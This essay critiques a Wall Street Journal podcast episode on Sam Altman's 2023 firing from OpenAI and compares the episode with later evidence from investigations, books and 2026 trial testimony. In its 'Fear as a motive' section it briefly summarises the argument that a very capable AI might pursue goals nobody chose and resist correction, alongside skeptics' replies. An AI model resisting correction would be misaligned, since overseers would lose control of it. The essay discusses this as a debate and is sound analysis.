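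### What Toner would and wouldn't say

OpenAI declined to make Altman available, but Toner agreed to an interview, which The Wall Street Journal advertised as exclusive. She reveals little in it. Linebaugh asks about Altman's relationship with the board, whether anyone was concerned that OpenAI was on the verge of AGI, and whether Toner had told the board about her paper. Toner declines to answer any of these questions, saying only "Pass" to the one about AGI.

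She says that OpenAI's internal investigation was still under way and that she didn't want to interfere with it. She does point out that several news outlets had reported "manipulative and power hungry behavior" by Altman in previous jobs and problems within OpenAI's management. This comes close to endorsing the reports, but she adds no evidence of her own. Her refusal to discuss AGI doesn't suggest that the board had seen something alarming, since she also refused to discuss a publicly available paper.

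### The revolt

The board had expected the firing to calm the company. Instead, Brockman quit in solidarity with Altman, and three top researchers followed him. At a staff meeting, employees asked Sutskever whether they would ever find out what Altman had done, and he said no. On Sunday the directors hired Emmett Shear, a former technology executive, as interim chief executive. Employees responded to the announcement on Slack with middle-finger emojis.

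Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone at OpenAI who wanted to follow them. In a letter to the board, employees threatened to accept the offer unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. OpenAI says more than 95% of its 770 employees signed.

Hagey tells Linebaugh that employees supported Altman partly because they found him inspiring and enjoyed working on an important product. They were also about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at almost $90 billion, and the firing had put the sale on hold. The letter is poor evidence about Altman's honesty, because an employee who believed every complaint against him still had good reasons to sign it.

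OpenAI's defense has the same weakness. A spokesperson told Linebaugh's team that the senior leaders were unanimous in wanting Altman back, and that this support showed he was an effective chief executive. Yet some senior executives had complained to the board about him only weeks before. They may have changed their minds or preferred Altman to the collapse of the company.

Vinod Khosla, who had put $50 million into OpenAI as its first venture investor, is the directors' most outspoken critic in the episode. He says he decided within 24 hours that a "kooky board" was doing "kooky things". By then he had talked to Altman but knew the directors' side only from their public statement. His better argument is that even a board struggles to impose its will on a team that stands behind its leader, and he expected the staff to support Altman. In podcast clips that Linebaugh plays, Altman describes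 his confusion on the day and calls the experience a "blessing in disguise" because of the empathy he gained, but he doesn't respond to the accusations.

Then Sutskever signed the employees' letter and said he regretted his part in the firing. Hagey says his reversal suggested the board "really wasn't right" and left the directors with nothing more to say. Altman was back as chief executive by Tuesday evening, and Toner and one other independent director resigned.

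### What later evidence confirms and corrects

Because the directors had given no details, people guessed at hidden reasons for the firing. Linebaugh plays a clip of Elon Musk saying he was worried OpenAI had discovered "some dangerous element of AI". Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, presented this as a guess.

Later evidence is strongly against him. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people for OpenAI's new board. The summary that OpenAI published in March 2024 attributes the decision to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Toner also rejected the idea that a technical advance had frightened the board. Brockman, who took the opposite side in the dispute, agrees with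 her on this point. In Stratechery's 2026 *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he blames "interpersonal tensions" that the company had not dealt with early enough.

WilmerHale's conclusions call for some caution because the two directors who oversaw the review, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. OpenAI also released only a summary of the report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted. The lawyers found that the old board had acted within its authority but too quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. They also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal", which leaves open whether it justified removal.

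In a podcast interview transcribed in *Helen Toner ex-OpenAI board member we learned about ChatGPT*, Toner says the press overplayed her paper. The dispute over it took place in late October 2023, when the directors were already talking seriously about firing Altman. Linebaugh calls it one paper cut among several, but she covers it first and at length, so listeners could easily take it for the start of the trouble. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that in video testimony for the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, Toner instead traced the decision to a conversation in which Sutskever confided his concerns, and said there was "no one single cause".

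Sutskever's testimony changes his part in the story more. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), which Seetharaman helped report, he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote. At the board's request, he wrote up his evidence in a 52-page document. In the episode, he seems to reach his conclusion only after the other executives complain.

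He also testified that he and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". Murati told the court that Altman was "creating chaos" and said opposite things to different people, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). If she was among the executives who went to the board, their list and Sutskever's were probably not independent. The number of executives who complained is also unclear. Linebaugh describes a group, while Gizmodo quotes Toner describing two people who brought screenshots.

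Sutskever's court testimony contradicts Hagey's interpretation of his reversal. Sutskever said he supported Altman's return to save OpenAI from destruction, and he still described Altman's conduct as harmful to the goal of building safe AGI. He now runs a competing company, which is a reason to treat his testimony with caution. But he also said his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, so he could have lost a lot of money by damaging the company.

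### What the board thought Altman had lied about

The alleged lies described in the episode are mostly about people, such as who would run research or who wanted Toner gone. The most important allegations added since the series came in 2024, when Toner said Altman had also given the board inaccurate information, on several occasions, about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. She said he also hadn't told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as having no financial interest in the company.

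Hagey reported similar details in her 2025 book, *The Optimist*. TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), which summarizes a published extract, says the directors discovered that Altman had misrepresented safety approvals for GPT-4 improvements and had failed to tell them about a test Microsoft ran in India.

WilmerHale therefore separates safety from trust too sharply. The directors' job was to check that OpenAI was being careful, and they depended on its chief executive for much of the information. If they couldn't believe him, they had no good way of knowing whether the products were safe, even if they didn't think any of them was dangerous.

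Toner's best-known example is weaker. She said the board learned about ChatGPT's launch on Twitter. But Brockman told Stratechery that the company considered ChatGPT a "low-key research preview" and had to pay about 200 people to test it. Altman may have thought the launch too minor to mention.

Hagey has also put more emphasis on power. In TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit*, she describes a "year-long power struggle" over who should sit on the board, which Linebaugh barely mentions apart from the fight over Toner. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI #12*, called Hagey's later reporting by far the most complete account of the firing, though he also thought it confirmed his own. That reporting isn't a fully independent check on the episode, because Hagey was one of the reporters behind both.

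Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker published a separate investigation in April 2026. Farrow said they had interviewed more than 100 people and obtained over 200 pages of documents, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. They too describe a pattern of behavior rather than a single dispute. Their material includes notes by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI around the end of 2020, so at least some of the distrust predates Toner's time on the board. According to Tech Brew, their larger argument is that OpenAI abandoned its safety commitments as it grew. That argument goes well beyond what Linebaugh's team claimed, and two of the main witnesses, Amodei and Sutskever, lead rival companies.

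Altman's intentions are still in dispute, even after the verdict in Musk's lawsuit. He testified in May 2026 that he was an honest businessman. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported that he also said there had been "misunderstandings" but he "was not trying to deceive the board". Sutskever confirmed at the trial that the remaining directors had talked to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Linebaugh doesn't mention these talks, which make the weekend look less like a simple choice between Altman and Shear.

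### Fear as a motive

Near the end of the episode, Linebaugh says that OpenAI's founders dreamed of better medicine and education but also feared the destruction AI could cause. One of her colleagues, apparently Berber Jin, then says "that paranoia is baked into the whole industry" and into the odd way OpenAI put together its board.

Nobody in the episode examines whether the fear is reasonable or gives the arguments on either side. People who hold this fear usually argue that developers cannot reliably control a very capable system's goals, so it might pursue ones that nobody chose and resist correction. Skeptics doubt that machines will develop such goals, or expect engineers to fix problems as they come up. Toner was an obvious person to ask about the danger, but the finished episode includes only one question to her about AGI, which is how near it was.

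Calling the fear "paranoia" also dismisses it without an argument. Altman has expressed some of that fear himself. In 2025 he told Stratechery that there could still be "big risks in the future" and that he favored safety testing for the most advanced models. Whether the danger is real affects how one judges the whole story. If it is, the board's power to remove the chief executive was a safety measure that failed the first time the directors used it; if not, a strange corporate structure nearly ruined a successful company for no good reason.

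Linebaugh's team focuses more on whether good intentions can survive large amounts of money. A colleague, apparently Hagey, says that once enormous sums are involved, no governance structure can stop wealthy people from getting what they want. Toner and Tasha McCauley, another of the directors who fired Altman, made a similar point in an Economist article quoted by Hetzner, writing that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

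The share sale and Microsoft's job offers are good evidence for this. But the directors also failed to explain themselves, as Hagey points out earlier in the episode, and WilmerHale found that they hadn't expected the firing to destabilize the company. A better-prepared board might have kept the support of more staff. The claim about governance is also too broad, given that OpenAI kept its nonprofit in control in 2025 after talks with two state attorneys general. Toner and McCauley's version is easier to defend because it covers only companies that police themselves.

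### Whose view is it?

Linebaugh ends the story by saying that OpenAI has come to resemble the businesses its founders wanted it to differ from. Her last line is "OpenAI is the big tech of AI." The narration is a team's work, but she shares responsibility for it as host and probably still executive editor. Readers can reasonably treat the line as a conclusion she was willing to present, but not as a statement of her personal beliefs.

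It is also a judgment about business, which Linebaugh supports by saying that OpenAI was selling products, had opened an app store and wanted to make billions of dollars. Someone could agree with all of that whether they thought AI was harmless or might kill everyone. The remarks about paranoia and money are closer to opinions about AI and the people who build it, but her colleagues made them. The producers placed these remarks between passages of narration, so a listener could easily remember them as the host's.

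Linebaugh's questions are more spontaneous than the script. For example, she compares the staff revolt to a mutiny and asks Hagey who won. She also asks Toner about AGI, a possibility that many people were discussing at the time and that a good interviewer would raise whether or not she believed it. After the credits she tells a chatbot that the series was about it and asks if it has anything to say. It answers with pleasantries about staying informed, and she thanks it.

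Linebaugh never says in the episode whether she herself thinks advanced AI is dangerous. The 2021 newsletter interview is in her own words, but it was about her career, and she gave it more than a year before ChatGPT came out.
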